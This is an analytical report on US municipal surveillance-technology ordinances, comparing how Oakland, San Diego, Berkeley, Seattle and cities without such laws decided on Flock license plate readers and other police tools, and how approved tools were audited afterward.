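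The laws were fairly strong as written. Ten of the 14 covered equipment obtained through federal programs, and eight let residents sue in some form. They were weaker on vendors' nondisclosure agreements, which can keep a tool secret even from courts. Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs banned these agreements, while Seattle and Berkeley required the city to publish them.

Some of her classifications are now out of date. She listed Somerville as inactive, but according to Restore the Fourth, its council has since scrutinized impact reports. She couldn't verify Nashville, whose council has since refused two proposals. That would bring the number of active places to at least nine. The number of laws has nearly doubled since her study, and nobody seems to have repeated it for the larger group.

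Southerland looked at fewer places in more depth. He chose Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco because they were the only cities whose laws relied on an advisory body like the one in the ACLU's model. He read minutes, reports and news coverage, and interviewed people who served on the boards. He credits the laws with revealing tools that nobody outside government knew about and with providing a way to limit or ban some of them. But apart from bans, he found "scant evidence that they have been central in stopping police surveillance technologies".

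One of his explanations is that when a law first takes effect, reviewers spend their time on tools that police already own, and approving those is easier than stopping a purchase. The record since then mostly supports him. Seattle's 28 older tools all passed review, while the known withdrawals in Seattle, Oakland and Somerville involved tools the police did not yet have. Fusus in Nashville is the main exception.

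Southerland also found that all four cities had left out the ACLU model's 180-day limit on using older tools without approval. In early 2022, San Francisco's police listed 44 technologies, and two had an approved policy.

### Whether approval protects the tools

Campaigners who support the ordinances see this record as evidence of real control. EFF stresses that communities can refuse a tool outright, and Restore the Fourth argues that police sometimes give up a tool to avoid the approval process. S.T.O.P. saw early gains in what the public could learn, but accused New York's police of systematically evading the city's weaker law.

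Abolitionists, who want to end police surveillance rather than regulate it, think the ordinances can make matters worse. Groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argue that a tool looks legitimate once police complete the steps the law requires. In their view, officials can then answer later objections by saying the tool passed a public process, while the people most likely to organize against it have spent their time commenting on drafts.

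Soon after refusing Fusus, a connected camera system, Nashville's council considered an ordinance of "guardrails" for such systems. By March 2025 the ordinance was one vote away from passing, according to EFF. Council member Ginny Welsch called the guardrails "kind of a farce" because she didn't think any rule could make up for the loss of privacy. She also thought the rules would make it easier to approve Fusus.

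Some evidence from Seattle fits the abolitionists' account. The city had used most of its 28 tools without a council vote, and all of them now have council approval. The police have since extended plate readers from 11 vehicles to the whole patrol fleet. Lee told Southerland that campaigning for its own recommendations would take the working group so much time that it would impede the group's work. Lee's organization could have spent its unpaid hours in the group on a public campaign like the one that shrank Oakland's Domain Awareness Center.

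But tools have also spread in places without any review, and Oakland's record is evidence against the abolitionists' position. The commission's review of a single product there led to a ban on predictive policing. Protesters would have had trouble demanding a ban on software they had never heard of. In Seattle, a 2020 records request revealed that a detective had used the facial recognition service Clearview AI. Because the ordinance made that use a violation, the detective was reprimanded, and campaigners used the case in a push that ended with King County banning government use of facial recognition in 2021.

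Southerland accepts much of the abolitionist criticism but still wants to keep the laws, because organizers could use them to push for bans and tougher rules. His position makes most sense in cities like Oakland, where the board's members came out of a protest movement and knew how to use the process. The abolitionists' description is closer to what happened in Berkeley, where the oversight commission approved four tools with little recorded comment.

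## License plate readers in cities with and without an ordinance

Council votes on different tools are hard to compare, because a council may refuse one and approve another for reasons unrelated to the review. In 2025 and 2026, however, many US cities were deciding about the same product, license plate readers from Flock Safety. The company owns the readers it installs and charges police for access to the data. Some of these cities had surveillance ordinances and others did not, so comparing their decisions is the closest thing to a test of what councils do without a questionnaire.

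Most of the dispute is about who can search the data. A police department can search data from its own cameras and, depending on the settings, from those of other departments across the state or the country. A 2015 California law bars police from sharing plate data with federal agencies or agencies in other states. Opponents fear that immigration agents will get the data anyway, or that other states will use it to track people who travel for abortions. Supporters point to arrests and recovered cars.

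### How many places have dropped Flock

The fullest national count comes from Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker*, which lists cities, counties, sheriffs and institutions that ended, suspended or did not renew an agreement with Flock. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) put the total at 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Secure Justice campaigns against surveillance, and its tracker uses approximate dates and counts a pause the same as a cancellation.

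The number of cities pausing or canceling Flock contracts grew quickly. NBC News had found eight that did so between the summer and November 1, 2025, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025), which also reports that Flock signed 800 contracts that year. By March 2026, an advisory board in Berkeley was citing at least 42 cities.

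*San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (Axios, 2025) reported that more than 6,000 agencies use Flock's readers. If that is the right denominator, only about 4% had dropped or paused Flock by the end of August 2026. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) attributes the surge in agencies doing so to protests and reports of police abuse. In late August, the Republican governors of Texas and Florida also turned against the cameras. Surveillance ordinances had little to do with any of these developments.

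### Oakland approves against its board's advice

On February 4, 2021, long before the Flock dispute, Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission voted unanimously to advise the council to ban police from using plate readers for two years. The commission's *March 4th PAC Agenda Packet* (2021) lists 18 findings behind the advice. Many concerned record-keeping. The police had produced no annual reports or audits for five years, although their policy required both, and they admitted that their system could not support an audit. They wanted to keep data for a year, but their own analysis showed that most searches had turned up data less than a month old.

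The commission also found no evidence that the 147 emails police cited in 2019 to justify their retention period ever existed. Southerland says members read what are probably the same emails and found that they supported a shorter period. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the commission's is earlier.

The two-year ban never took effect. In May 2021 a council committee instead ordered the police to give the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission their reports and audits. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reported that in August the police had again failed to produce everything. That November, the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, who still wanted the ban, told the commission that the police had shortened the retention period but that many of its other findings still stood.

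The committee sent the question back to the commission in September 2022. Local News Matters' *At an impasse* (2022) reported that police wanted to spend $16,000 on a software upgrade so the system could produce the data the commission had asked for. A month later, City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement* (2022) announced a deal between the police chief and Hofer. KALW's *Oakland City Council vote allows for continued use* (2022) reported that the council let the police keep the readers.

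Before it opposed Flock, the commission recommended a policy that would have let the police install roughly 300 Flock cameras and keep the data for 30 days, Local News Matters reported. In 2019 the police had asked to keep data for two years, and in 2021 for one year. Review probably contributed to this reduction, because the commission had used the police's own figures to criticize the retention period. But some cities without an ordinance also keep plate data for only 30 days, so Oakland might have adopted that limit anyway.

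In 2024 the California Highway Patrol, a state agency, hired Flock to install 480 cameras in Oakland and on nearby highways, and Oakland's police signed an agreement to use the data. By the time the city council considered a contract of its own, the police had been using the system for more than a year.

That proposal, for $2.25 million over two years, covered 290 plate readers, 40 new video cameras and a link to privately owned cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against it in October 2025. On November 18 the council's Public Safety Committee tied 2–2 after more than 100 people had signed up to speak, most of them against. Oakland North reported that the tie would keep the contract from going to the full council, but another committee put it on the council's agenda. The council approved it 7–1 on December 16, according to Local News Matters and KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock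 Safety for license-plate cameras*.

Before the vote, council members Charlene Wang and Rowena Brown added conditions that strengthened the limits on sharing data with agencies outside California and required five independent audits during the contract. The conditions may have persuaded Brown, who had voted against the proposal in committee and now voted for it. They were material because they affect who sees the data, and they addressed the privacy concerns behind the commission's vote. But opponents had raised the same concerns at every meeting, so the council might have added the conditions without a commission.

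The conditions fell far short of what opponents wanted. In *Shut Down Flock Safety's Mass Surveillance Network* (2025), a letter sent the day before the committee tied, the ACLU of Northern California had asked the council to reject both the contract and the use policy.

### San Diego approves, then cancels

San Diego has shut down its streetlight cameras twice, and the first time it had no ordinance. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras, recounts the history. The city had about 3,000 streetlights with cameras, and it turned them all off by late summer 2020 after an outcry over police use. The coalition that formed during that fight helped create the 2022 ordinance.

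The police asked for cameras again in 2023, this time with plate readers. The Privacy Advisory Board advised the council against approving them. *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (Axios, 2023) reported that the council approved the system that August, with a 30-day limit on plate data.

In November 2025 the board tried again. News reports described its advice as a call to stop using the readers, but the advice was more conditional than that. San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025) asked the council to halt their use until the police made four changes:

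- get a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy and that there had been no unreported access to the data
- have someone qualified regularly check Flock's security
- summarize residents' complaints and respond to them
- set down in writing which security tasks belonged to the police and which to the city's IT department

The board had noticed that nobody at the city seemed to be reading Flock's own audit reports, and that the one Flock supplied did not cover privacy. It also questioned the police's statistics, because the police had reported that the readers assisted in 11 homicide cases but not how many homicides the city has in a year. On the same day, the board unanimously supported the revised use policy, provided that the police made further changes, according to minutes from the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026).

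KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reported that a council committee voted unanimously a week later to set the advice aside. On December 9 the full council unanimously approved 52 of 54 police technologies. It approved the streetlight cameras 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3, although most of the hundreds of people at the meeting opposed the readers. According to Axios, the police accepted, or agreed to consider, most of the board's recommendations, so the advice may have changed how they ran the system even though it didn't change the vote.

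The day after the vote, the council's two leaders asked the police to look at other vendors. LaCava and Lee (2025), in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, cited changes at the federal level since the city signed its contract in 2023 and residents' concerns about Flock in particular.

Opponents gained a majority on October 13, 2026, when Stephen Whitburn came out against the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). On November 16 the council voted 7–0 to end it, with two members absent. In December 2025, three members had voted no and one had not voted, so if the membership was the same, at least three of the five supporters must have switched.

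NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that several council members changed their positions around the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. The Union-Tribune also cited distrust of the police and fears about the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, and reported that San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers.

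The board had recommended against the readers twice, and the council overruled it both times. News between December 2025 and November 2026 led the council to reverse itself, but the board's work may have made the reversal easier, because anyone arguing for cancellation could point to a public document listing what the police had not checked.

### Berkeley cuts the package down

Berkeley is the clearest case of a review shaping a decision about Flock. In early 2026 the police wanted to renew their plate readers and buy drones, fixed cameras and investigative software, all from Flock. They also wanted a policy for live video from private cameras. The city's Police Accountability Board objected to the contract that would have governed all of this.

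Berkeley's Police Accountability Board received the Flock contract less than 27 hours before its March 11 meeting. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) lists contract terms that none of the police's impact reports had disclosed. Flock could keep anonymized data forever and change the platform without the city's consent. If something went wrong, Flock would owe at most a year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per program. The city could end the contract early only by proving a serious breach that Flock had failed to fix within 30 days.

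The board asked the council to delay its vote and require nine changes to the contract, writing that "the city's leverage is highest before signing." It also asked the council to commission one assessment of the whole system, because the police had written a separate report for each tool and none considered what the tools could do together, such as identifying a car by its plate and sending a drone after it.

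City staff, by contrast, wrote in their slides for the March 24 meeting (City of Berkeley, 2026) that Flock had accepted every change the city proposed, that the city owned even the anonymized data, and that the contract included financial penalties like those Oakland had approved in December. Either the terms improved after the board wrote its letter or the two sides read them differently.

The council put off the decision until May 7 and heard 156 speakers. Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) records two main votes. Members voted 8–1 against signing the full contract. They then voted 5–4 to extend the plate readers for 12 months and ask staff to seek bids from other companies for each part of the system.

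| What the police asked for | What the council did |
|---|---|
| Plate readers for two years, up to $330,000 | One year, up to $200,000 |
| Drones, up to $750,000 | Amended use policy, no contract |
| Fixed cameras, up to $310,000 | Amended use policy, no contract |
| Flock Nova software, up to $75,000 | No contract |
| Policy for live video from private cameras | Sent to a committee |

All five requests were materially changed, though the plate readers had their term shortened rather than their funding cut. Before the year ends, the council must receive a report on how well the plate readers work and whether the police have followed the rules. The council also asked staff to explore a penalty of $290,000 for each violation, roughly four times the annual fees for one program.

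The council's response overlapped substantially with the board's letter. The council delayed the vote, rejected the contract as written and asked for tougher terms. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) quotes a member who wanted an assessment of the "surveillance system as a whole", which is close to the board's request. The board was not the only influence, since hundreds of people wrote to the council and another city commission had asked it to cancel all of Flock's contracts. But letters opposing surveillance would not usually object that a contract's liability clause was too weak.

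This is a big change from the four approvals Berkeley's earlier police commission had given by 2022, with almost no recorded objections. The same ordinance, passed in 2018, applied both times, so a strong law did not guarantee a strong review. By 2026 the city had a different board, and the public was paying much more attention.

Cambridge, which also has an ordinance, ended its contract too, according to Smalley and a Berkeley commission's list of cancellations (City of Berkeley, 2026). The list dates the cancellation to 2026. Neither source gives a vote or a reason, so the case adds to the count but can't show whether the ordinance mattered.

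### Cities with no known ordinance

Mountain View reached a decision faster than any of the cities above. Its police discovered that Flock had switched on settings that let outside agencies search the city's data. One let in federal agencies. Another, active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras, let more than 250 California agencies run about 600,000 unauthorized searches, according to the Berkeley board's letter. The police chief turned off the cameras on February 2, 2026, and the council voted unanimously on February 24 to end the contract, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). The cameras were already off when dozens of residents spoke for cancellation, as San José Spotlight (2026) reported.

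Santa Cruz had canceled its contract with Flock in January, after learning in November that federal agencies could access its data. The police chief said there was no evidence that they had used it. One council member proposed keeping the contract with tighter limits on sharing, but nobody seconded the motion because members no longer trusted the company, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026). In El Cerrito, near Berkeley, the council voted 3–2 in May not to renew its Flock contract, which would have cost $105,000 a year, according to Contra Costa News' *El Cerrito Votes to End Flock Contract, Cameras Go Dark June 7* (2026).

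League City, Texas, voted 25,436 to 21,673 (54%) against keeping the city's 55 cameras, according to the unofficial count in Percival (2026), *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*. The November 3 ballot question was advisory, but the council had unanimously agreed in October to follow the result. Voters in York, Maine, approved a ban and also required a public vote on any future surveillance technology, which gives residents more control than a council ordinance does.

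Los Angeles announced in July that it would not renew its contract with Flock, mainly because of terms on who owns the data, though talks with the company continued. An inspector general's audit had found that in two months police investigated 161 owners of cars that Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The city's police commission then required public input and its own vote on any new plate reader contract, so the review requirement resulted from the dispute rather than shaping it. Centers (2026) reported in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* that Tempe, Arizona, shut off its 33 cameras in August and decided not to replace them.

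Other cities kept their cameras. In a nonbinding vote in September, all but three members of the Dallas council rejected a proposal to stop funding Flock (Cardona, 2026, *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras*). In Newburgh, New York, a vote to cancel Flock failed in August (Guerra, 2026, *Newburgh City Council can't get Flock ban over the line*).

### The two groups side by side

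Nobody seems to have checked the local code of every city in the second group, so one or two might belong in the first.

| City | Ordinance? | Outcome | Vote | What seems to have moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Yes | Expanded with conditions, December 2025 | 7–1 | Concern about crime |
| San Diego | Yes | Kept in December 2025, ended in November 2026 | 5–3, then 7–0 | Suspected misuse by an officer, distrust of federal government |
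| Berkeley | Yes | Readers kept for a year, expansion stopped, May 2026 | 5–4 and 8–1 | Review, public pressure |
| Cambridge | Yes | Ended | Unknown | Unknown |
| Santa Cruz | None known | Ended, January 2026 | Unknown | Possible federal access, distrust of Flock |
| Mountain View | None known | Ended, February 2026 | Unanimous | Unauthorized searches |
| El Cerrito | None known | Not renewed, May 2026 | 3–2 | Unclear |
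| Los Angeles | None known | Not renewed, July 2026, talks continuing | Police decision | Contract terms, audit |
| Newburgh | None known | Kept, August 2026 | Motion to cancel failed | Unclear |
| Tempe | None known | Ended, August 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |
| Dallas | None known | Kept, September 2026 | All but three, nonbinding | Unclear |
| League City | None known | Voters chose to end, November 2026 | 54% of voters | Public vote |
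| York, Maine | None known | Voters approved a ban, November 2026 | Majority of voters | Public vote |

San José fits neither group because its privacy staff review surveillance tools under the city's own rules. In March 2026, its council kept the cameras but unanimously scaled back parts of the program, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

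Two of the four cities with an ordinance ended their use of Flock, compared with seven of the nine without one (counting Los Angeles). This is not good evidence that ordinances made cancellation less likely, because the second group is mostly cities that made news, and cancellations make news more often than routine renewals. Nationally, the share that had dropped Flock was about 4%, compared with 78% in the second group.

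A fairer comparison would cover every place with an ordinance. The ACLU counts 26 such laws. If those places had dropped Flock at the national rate of 4%, about one would have done so, and at least two have. Two or more would drop it by chance about 28% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of a difference. The calculation assumes that all 26 places used Flock, which is unlikely, and that no others canceled, so the true rate for places with ordinances is probably higher than two in 26. The national rate has probably risen since August too.

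Cities in and around the San Francisco Bay Area offer the best comparison, since they share a state law, a vendor and much of the same news. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Oakland and Berkeley kept their plate readers, while Santa Cruz, Mountain View and El Cerrito gave theirs up. One explanation is that a city with a review process can act on its objections by adding audits and penalties, while a council without one is more likely to face a simple choice between renewing and canceling. Abolitionist critics of the ordinances predict roughly this. But San José added conditions without an ordinance, and Santa Cruz rejected the option of adding them.

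Oakland also has much more crime than Mountain View, and its police department had 509 officers when a city study recommended 877. A business owner in Oakland might accept risks that a council in a safer suburb would not.

### Data retention around San Diego

Ordinances could affect the terms on which police use a tool more than whether they use it. KPBS listed how long police in San Diego County may keep plate data.

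| Agency | Time limit |
|---|---|
| San Diego, La Mesa, National City | 30 days |
| Sheriff's Office, Coronado, Oceanside, Carlsbad, Chula Vista | One year |
| Escondido | Two years |

San Diego is the only one of the nine cities known to have a surveillance ordinance, and its retention limit is tied for the shortest. That counts slightly in the ordinance's favor. But La Mesa and National City have the same limit with no known ordinance, so a city can set a short retention period without one.

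### What moved the votes

Unauthorized access to data had the most visible effect, but it did not always lead cities to give up the readers. It ended Flock's contract in Mountain View within weeks. In San Diego, a configuration error let other California agencies search the city's data in 2024, but the council still approved the readers a year later, after the police chief called the error "an honest miss". Berkeley's audit in July 2025 found that outside agencies had searched its data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies, but the council extended the use of the readers. The duration of the access may explain some of the difference, since San Diego's mayor described the access there as brief and Mountain View's lasted more than a year.

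Public pressure was high almost everywhere, so it explains the differences between cities poorly. Oakland's council heard 145 speakers and Berkeley's heard 156, and both kept the readers. San Diego's council approved them in December 2025 despite a hostile crowd. Pressure probably matters more when it lasts, and in San Diego the same coalition kept campaigning until the news changed.

San Diego reversed course because council members changed their minds, and in League City and York the voters decided directly. No city is known to have changed course because an election replaced council members.

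Advisory boards influenced the terms for using plate readers more than the decision to use them. Boards in all three cities opposed the police's main proposal, and each council kept the readers at its next vote. Review had a traceable effect in Berkeley, plausibly affected Oakland's conditions and retention period, and had no visible effect on the outcome of San Diego's votes.

### Why the comparison can't settle the question

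Cities that pass surveillance ordinances already differ from those that don't. Oakland and San Diego passed theirs after large protests over cameras, and the protesters stayed organized. Such cities would probably cancel license plate reader programs more often even if the ordinance did nothing, so a higher cancellation rate among them would not prove that review works. The bias can also run the other way, because a city that already limits data retention to 30 days and audits searches has less reason to cancel than one with no rules.

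The cities also did not decide independently of each other. Mountain View's discovery appeared in the Berkeley board's letter three weeks after Mountain View's council voted. Oakland's opponents urged the council to follow Richmond and Santa Cruz, which had recently shut down their Flock cameras, and Berkeley borrowed Oakland's penalties. If one city's review produces facts or contract terms that another city uses, the second city benefits from a questionnaire it did not complete, and comparing the two will understate the value of the review. Information also moved the other way, from Mountain View, which has no known ordinance, to the Berkeley board, which used it in a formal review.

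Mountain View's problem would have been hard to catch on any form completed before purchase, because Flock turned on the settings involved without telling the police. It went unnoticed for more than a year because nobody was reading the access logs. The Berkeley board responded by asking for audits of Berkeley's access logs at least monthly for as long as the city uses the system.

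## What happens after approval

After a council approves a tool with conditions, the police may use it for years. Ordinances rely on use policies and annual reports to hold the department to those conditions. In some cities, auditors check the department's work, or the council votes again on whether to keep the tool. Many of the laws let residents sue, and a department can discipline an officer who breaks the rules.

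Seattle and Oakland should be favorable cases, since Seattle has official reviewers for its surveillance tools and Oakland has an unusually independent advisory board.

### Seattle's yearly checks

Three offices in Seattle review surveillance tools every year. The Office of City Auditor checks whether departments other than the police complied with their approved impact reports, and the Office of Inspector General reviews the police. The Inspector General has to look at how often the police use each tool, whom they share data with, how well they protect that data and how the tool affects civil liberties. The city's chief technology officer reports on whether the tools affect some communities more than others.

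The yearly reports vary a lot in substance. *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Bland and Thakorlal, 2025), the auditor's review, covered only one technology, the transportation department's traffic cameras. In the chief technology officer's 2025 report, the police gave no figures for seven of their 13 tools, including GPS trackers and devices that extract data from phones, because police units don't record the information for each use. Four of the seven entries use the same sentence to claim that the police provide the same level of service to every neighborhood, which nobody can check without the figures.

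Staff at Seattle Information Technology said that departments lack people to collect the data and that vendors often don't design the tools to record it. That is a fair excuse for one year without the data, but the council approved some of these tools years ago and could have required a usable log as a condition of approval.

### How approved uses grow

A Seattle department that wants to use an approved tool in a new way needs a "material update", which the council passes as an ordinance. The council had passed five of these updates by September 2025. The city's advisory working group hears about each update but doesn't have to assess it. The ACLU's model bill is stricter because it requires the same procedure for a new use as for a new tool.

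| Tool | First approval | Update | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-sensing cameras on county helicopters | May 2021 | March 2023 | 22 |
| Plate readers on patrol cars | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 |
| Tracking devices | February 2023 | June 2025 | 28 |
| Police cameras | October 2024 | September 2025 | 11 |
| Crime center software | October 2024 | September 2025 | 11 |

The 2024 update let the police put plate readers on 360 vehicles instead of 11. Even if each new car scanned only a tenth as many plates as an original one, the daily total would have more than quadrupled from 37,000. The police kept the 90-day retention period, which the working group had objected to when there were only 11 cars, so the database would have grown by the same factor.

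The camera program grew even faster. The city opened its real-time crime center, where officers watch the camera feeds, on May 20, 2025. Sixteen weeks later, the council voted 7–2 to put cameras in three more areas and connect the city's traffic cameras (Sundberg, *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, 2026). *Seattle Moves Forward with Surveillance Expansion Despite Lack of Pilot Data* (Hacks & Wonks) puts the addition at more than 365 cameras.

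The council had approved the original cameras as a pilot, and the Inspector General had hired University of Pennsylvania researchers to evaluate it. The researchers had not finished when the council voted on the expansion. That same month, the police conceded in their entry in the yearly report that there was too little data for an accurate analysis. The city's Office for Civil Rights and Community Police Commission had both raised concerns about the expansion, and the police chief answered them in a memo to the council two days before the vote.

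The updates were public and the council voted on each one, but the 349 extra plate readers got a lighter review than the first 11. A department could avoid a full review of a large program by proposing a small one and enlarging it after approval, though nothing suggests that Seattle's police planned it that way.

Some of the growth didn't need an update. In 2024 the council approved cameras at 62 locations. Most poles hold several cameras, so by late 2026 those locations had about 308. Businesses and residents can also connect their own cameras to the crime center or register them so police can request footage. KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026) put the total at more than 1,300 connected or registered cameras.

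### The mayor's pause

Katie Wilson became mayor after campaigning against surveillance, and activists asked her to turn off all the police cameras. In March 2026 she kept the existing cameras on, except for one with a view of a clinic that provides reproductive and gender-affirming care. She postponed new cameras in Capitol Hill and the Central District until an audit was finished. Sundberg (2026) reported in *Wilson Pauses Surveillance Camera Expansion, Pending Data Security Audit* that the city would still install 26 cameras near the stadiums for the World Cup but leave them off unless the police identified a credible threat. The city later turned them on while hosting matches.

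Wilson also had every plate reader switched off, because a new Washington State law required it. The law limits data retention to 21 days and bans plate readers near places such as schools, courts, food banks and health clinics. Seattle's readers are on moving cars, so the police needed software to turn them off near those places. The working group had failed to get even a 45-day limit from the council, and the city's own review had never taken the whole fleet out of use.

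The city chose the Policing Project at New York University's law school to do the audit, at a cost of about $500,000, without asking for competing bids. Critics doubted the group's independence, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras?* Seattle's police chief had joined its advisory board in 2025, though he resigned before attending a meeting. Until 2022, the group had also run an ethics board for Axon, which supplies Seattle's cameras. But it had raised serious civil rights concerns about aerial surveillance by Baltimore's police in 2020.

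### What the reviewers found

The City Auditor and the Inspector General each published a review at the end of September 2026, before the Policing Project had finished. Between them, they found that the crime center was streaming traffic cameras it had no authorization to use, that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data, and that there were few safeguards for private cameras.

The Inspector General traced the last problem back to the questionnaire. The police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider integration of private cameras" when they developed and approved the impact reports, according to a passage quoted in *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026), an article on the activist news site Through the Static. About 900 of the cameras are private, and their owners share footage on request. The review was supposed to set limits on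 the system, but it mostly skipped this large part of it. The Inspector General gave the police until March 2027 to write rules.

Police policy already prohibits officers from watching the cameras for trouble when they have no incident to respond to. But analysts could open any feed without entering a case number or a reason, so the Inspector General concluded that the department had no way to prevent, control or audit improper viewing. The Inspector General asked the police to start requiring a reason by October 16.

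The reviewers also found five places where cameras could see private areas such as apartment or hotel windows. They found no improper sharing in the 2025 activity logs, which is reassuring, but the logs couldn't show why an analyst had been watching.

The Policing Project published its audit on November 9 and made 19 recommendations (Barnett, 2026, *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*). The police kept some footage indefinitely and had no formal written policy on data retention or on when officers may use the center. *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (Gaitán, 2026) reported that some of the safeguards relied on informal procedures. The auditors also wanted the police to fix AI searches that left no log, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). These searches look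 for objects or clothing and sometimes return wrong results, such as a pigeon when police tested a search for a person in gray pants and a gray shirt.

The most contentious recommendation was that police get a warrant before they use stored footage to trace someone's past movements. The warrant requirement would not apply in emergencies or to checking the cameras at a crime scene. The auditors took no position on whether the city should expand the system. But Katie Kinsey, the Policing Project's chief of staff, said the city should adopt the recommendations if the center kept operating.

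Wilson announced the next day that the expansion would go ahead immediately. Barnett reported that the expansion was subject to a handful of the audit's requirements (*Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*, 2026). The city would spend several months on the rest, including how long police can keep video and who can see it, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026).

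In March, Mayor Wilson had said she would probably expand the system if the audit found that the data was secure and there was no concern about federal agencies getting it. The auditors listed federal access as one of the system's shortcomings and did not examine cybersecurity (Sundberg, 2026, *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*). The audit therefore did not meet her conditions, but she approved the expansion anyway.

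The pause delayed the cameras by nearly eight months. It may still lead to real limits, since the city says it will adopt many of the recommendations. But the city gave up its best leverage by approving the cameras first, so the police now have less reason to accept a warrant rule that one of the auditors called "a hard pill" for them to swallow.

### The detective who used Clearview AI

In November 2020 a complaint led Seattle's Office of Police Accountability to investigate a detective who had used Clearview AI, which matches a photograph of a face against images from the internet. The investigators decided that the surveillance ordinance did not cover what he had done, although people sometimes cite the case as one in which the ordinance led to a punishment.

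The Seattle Office of Police Accountability's *Closed Case Summary* (2021) describes a detective who heard about Clearview from another student on a training course in October 2019 and signed up for a free trial with his police email address. He ran about 30 searches, ten for Seattle cases and 20 for other agencies, and got one match, for another agency. He told no supervisor and kept no record of the searches.

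The ordinance defines surveillance technology as technology that lets someone "observe or analyze the movements, behavior, or actions of identifiable individuals". The investigators reasoned that Clearview falls outside this definition because it only searches a database of public images. That is a narrow reading, and San Diego's broader definition would almost certainly have covered Clearview.

The detective got a one-day suspension without pay for unprofessional conduct. The department had publicly ended its use of facial recognition in 2018, and he had called Clearview a controversial "gray area". The investigators found no other officer who had used it.

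They also found that the police had no policy on the ordinance and had given officers no training on it. The accountability office had already recommended both after an earlier case in which the same detective used a drone. A November 2020 email reminded all staff of the ordinance but did not mention facial recognition. The department had completed impact reports on its official tools without making sure that officers knew the law.

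The consequences outside the department were larger. The ACLU called on the mayor to ban facial recognition, according to PubliCola's *ACLU Calls on Durkan to Ban Facial Recognition Software* (2020), and campaigners used the case to push for King County's ban. The yearly reports could not have revealed the searches, because they cover only tools the police have declared.

### Oakland's reports and lawsuits

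Oakland's police kept their plate readers despite going five years without the reports and audits their policy required. Privacy advocates sued the city in 2021 and 2025 over how the police handled plate data, but the readers were still in use in 2026. The lawsuits may have pressured the police to keep better records, and the city has produced reports since.

On the evening of June 4, 2026, the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission accepted six annual reports, each by a vote of 5–0, according to the minutes in its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Four of the reports, on drones, heat-sensing cameras, live-stream transmitters and a violence prevention database, drew no discussion. For each of the six, the commission adopted nearly the same finding, that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are safeguarded.

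An uneventful report on a rarely used camera may not need much discussion. The commission did question the police about the plate readers, and that discussion led it to recommend letting police share plate data with the public works department and the City Attorney's office to investigate illegal dumping. It asked the police to explain in their next annual report how well this had worked. The change is small and reasonable, but it means that the annual report led to a recommendation for wider use of the tool.

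The only substantive item on the agenda for the next meeting, on July 2, was a report on allegations that two regional police networks had accessed Flock data in violation of California's law on plate readers. The minutes of the June discussion mention no such access. The police had assured the commission that they review each request for data, but that review does not detect searches by agencies with direct access to the data.

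The June reports can't show whether Oakland is meeting the conditions in its new Flock contract, because they cover 2025 and the council approved the contract on December 16 of that year. The first annual report to cover those conditions, including the five independent audits, should come in 2027. The commission may struggle to scrutinize that report, since only five members attended its June meeting, the minimum needed to hold one.

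### When a condition counts as a change

A condition changes how police use a tool only if officers follow it. Some conditions, such as Oakland's limits on which drones it may buy, need little enforcement, but most depend on officers' behavior and on somebody noticing when they break a rule.

| Condition | What went wrong | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle police have ended facial recognition | A detective ran about 30 searches | Public records request | One-day suspension |
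| Seattle police don't watch cameras without an incident | No record of why analysts were watching | Inspector General's review | Police asked to require a reason |
| Seattle's crime center streams only authorized traffic cameras | It streamed others | City reviews | Expansion went ahead |
| Oakland police audit their plate readers | No audits for five years | Advisory commission | Council kept the readers |

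None of these breaches ended the use of an approved tool. Official reviewers found all of them except the Clearview searches, which a member of the public uncovered. That record counts in favor of having reviewers. An unenforced rule can also be useful later. The Inspector General could identify the gap in Seattle's camera logs only because the policy had prohibited a certain kind of viewing.

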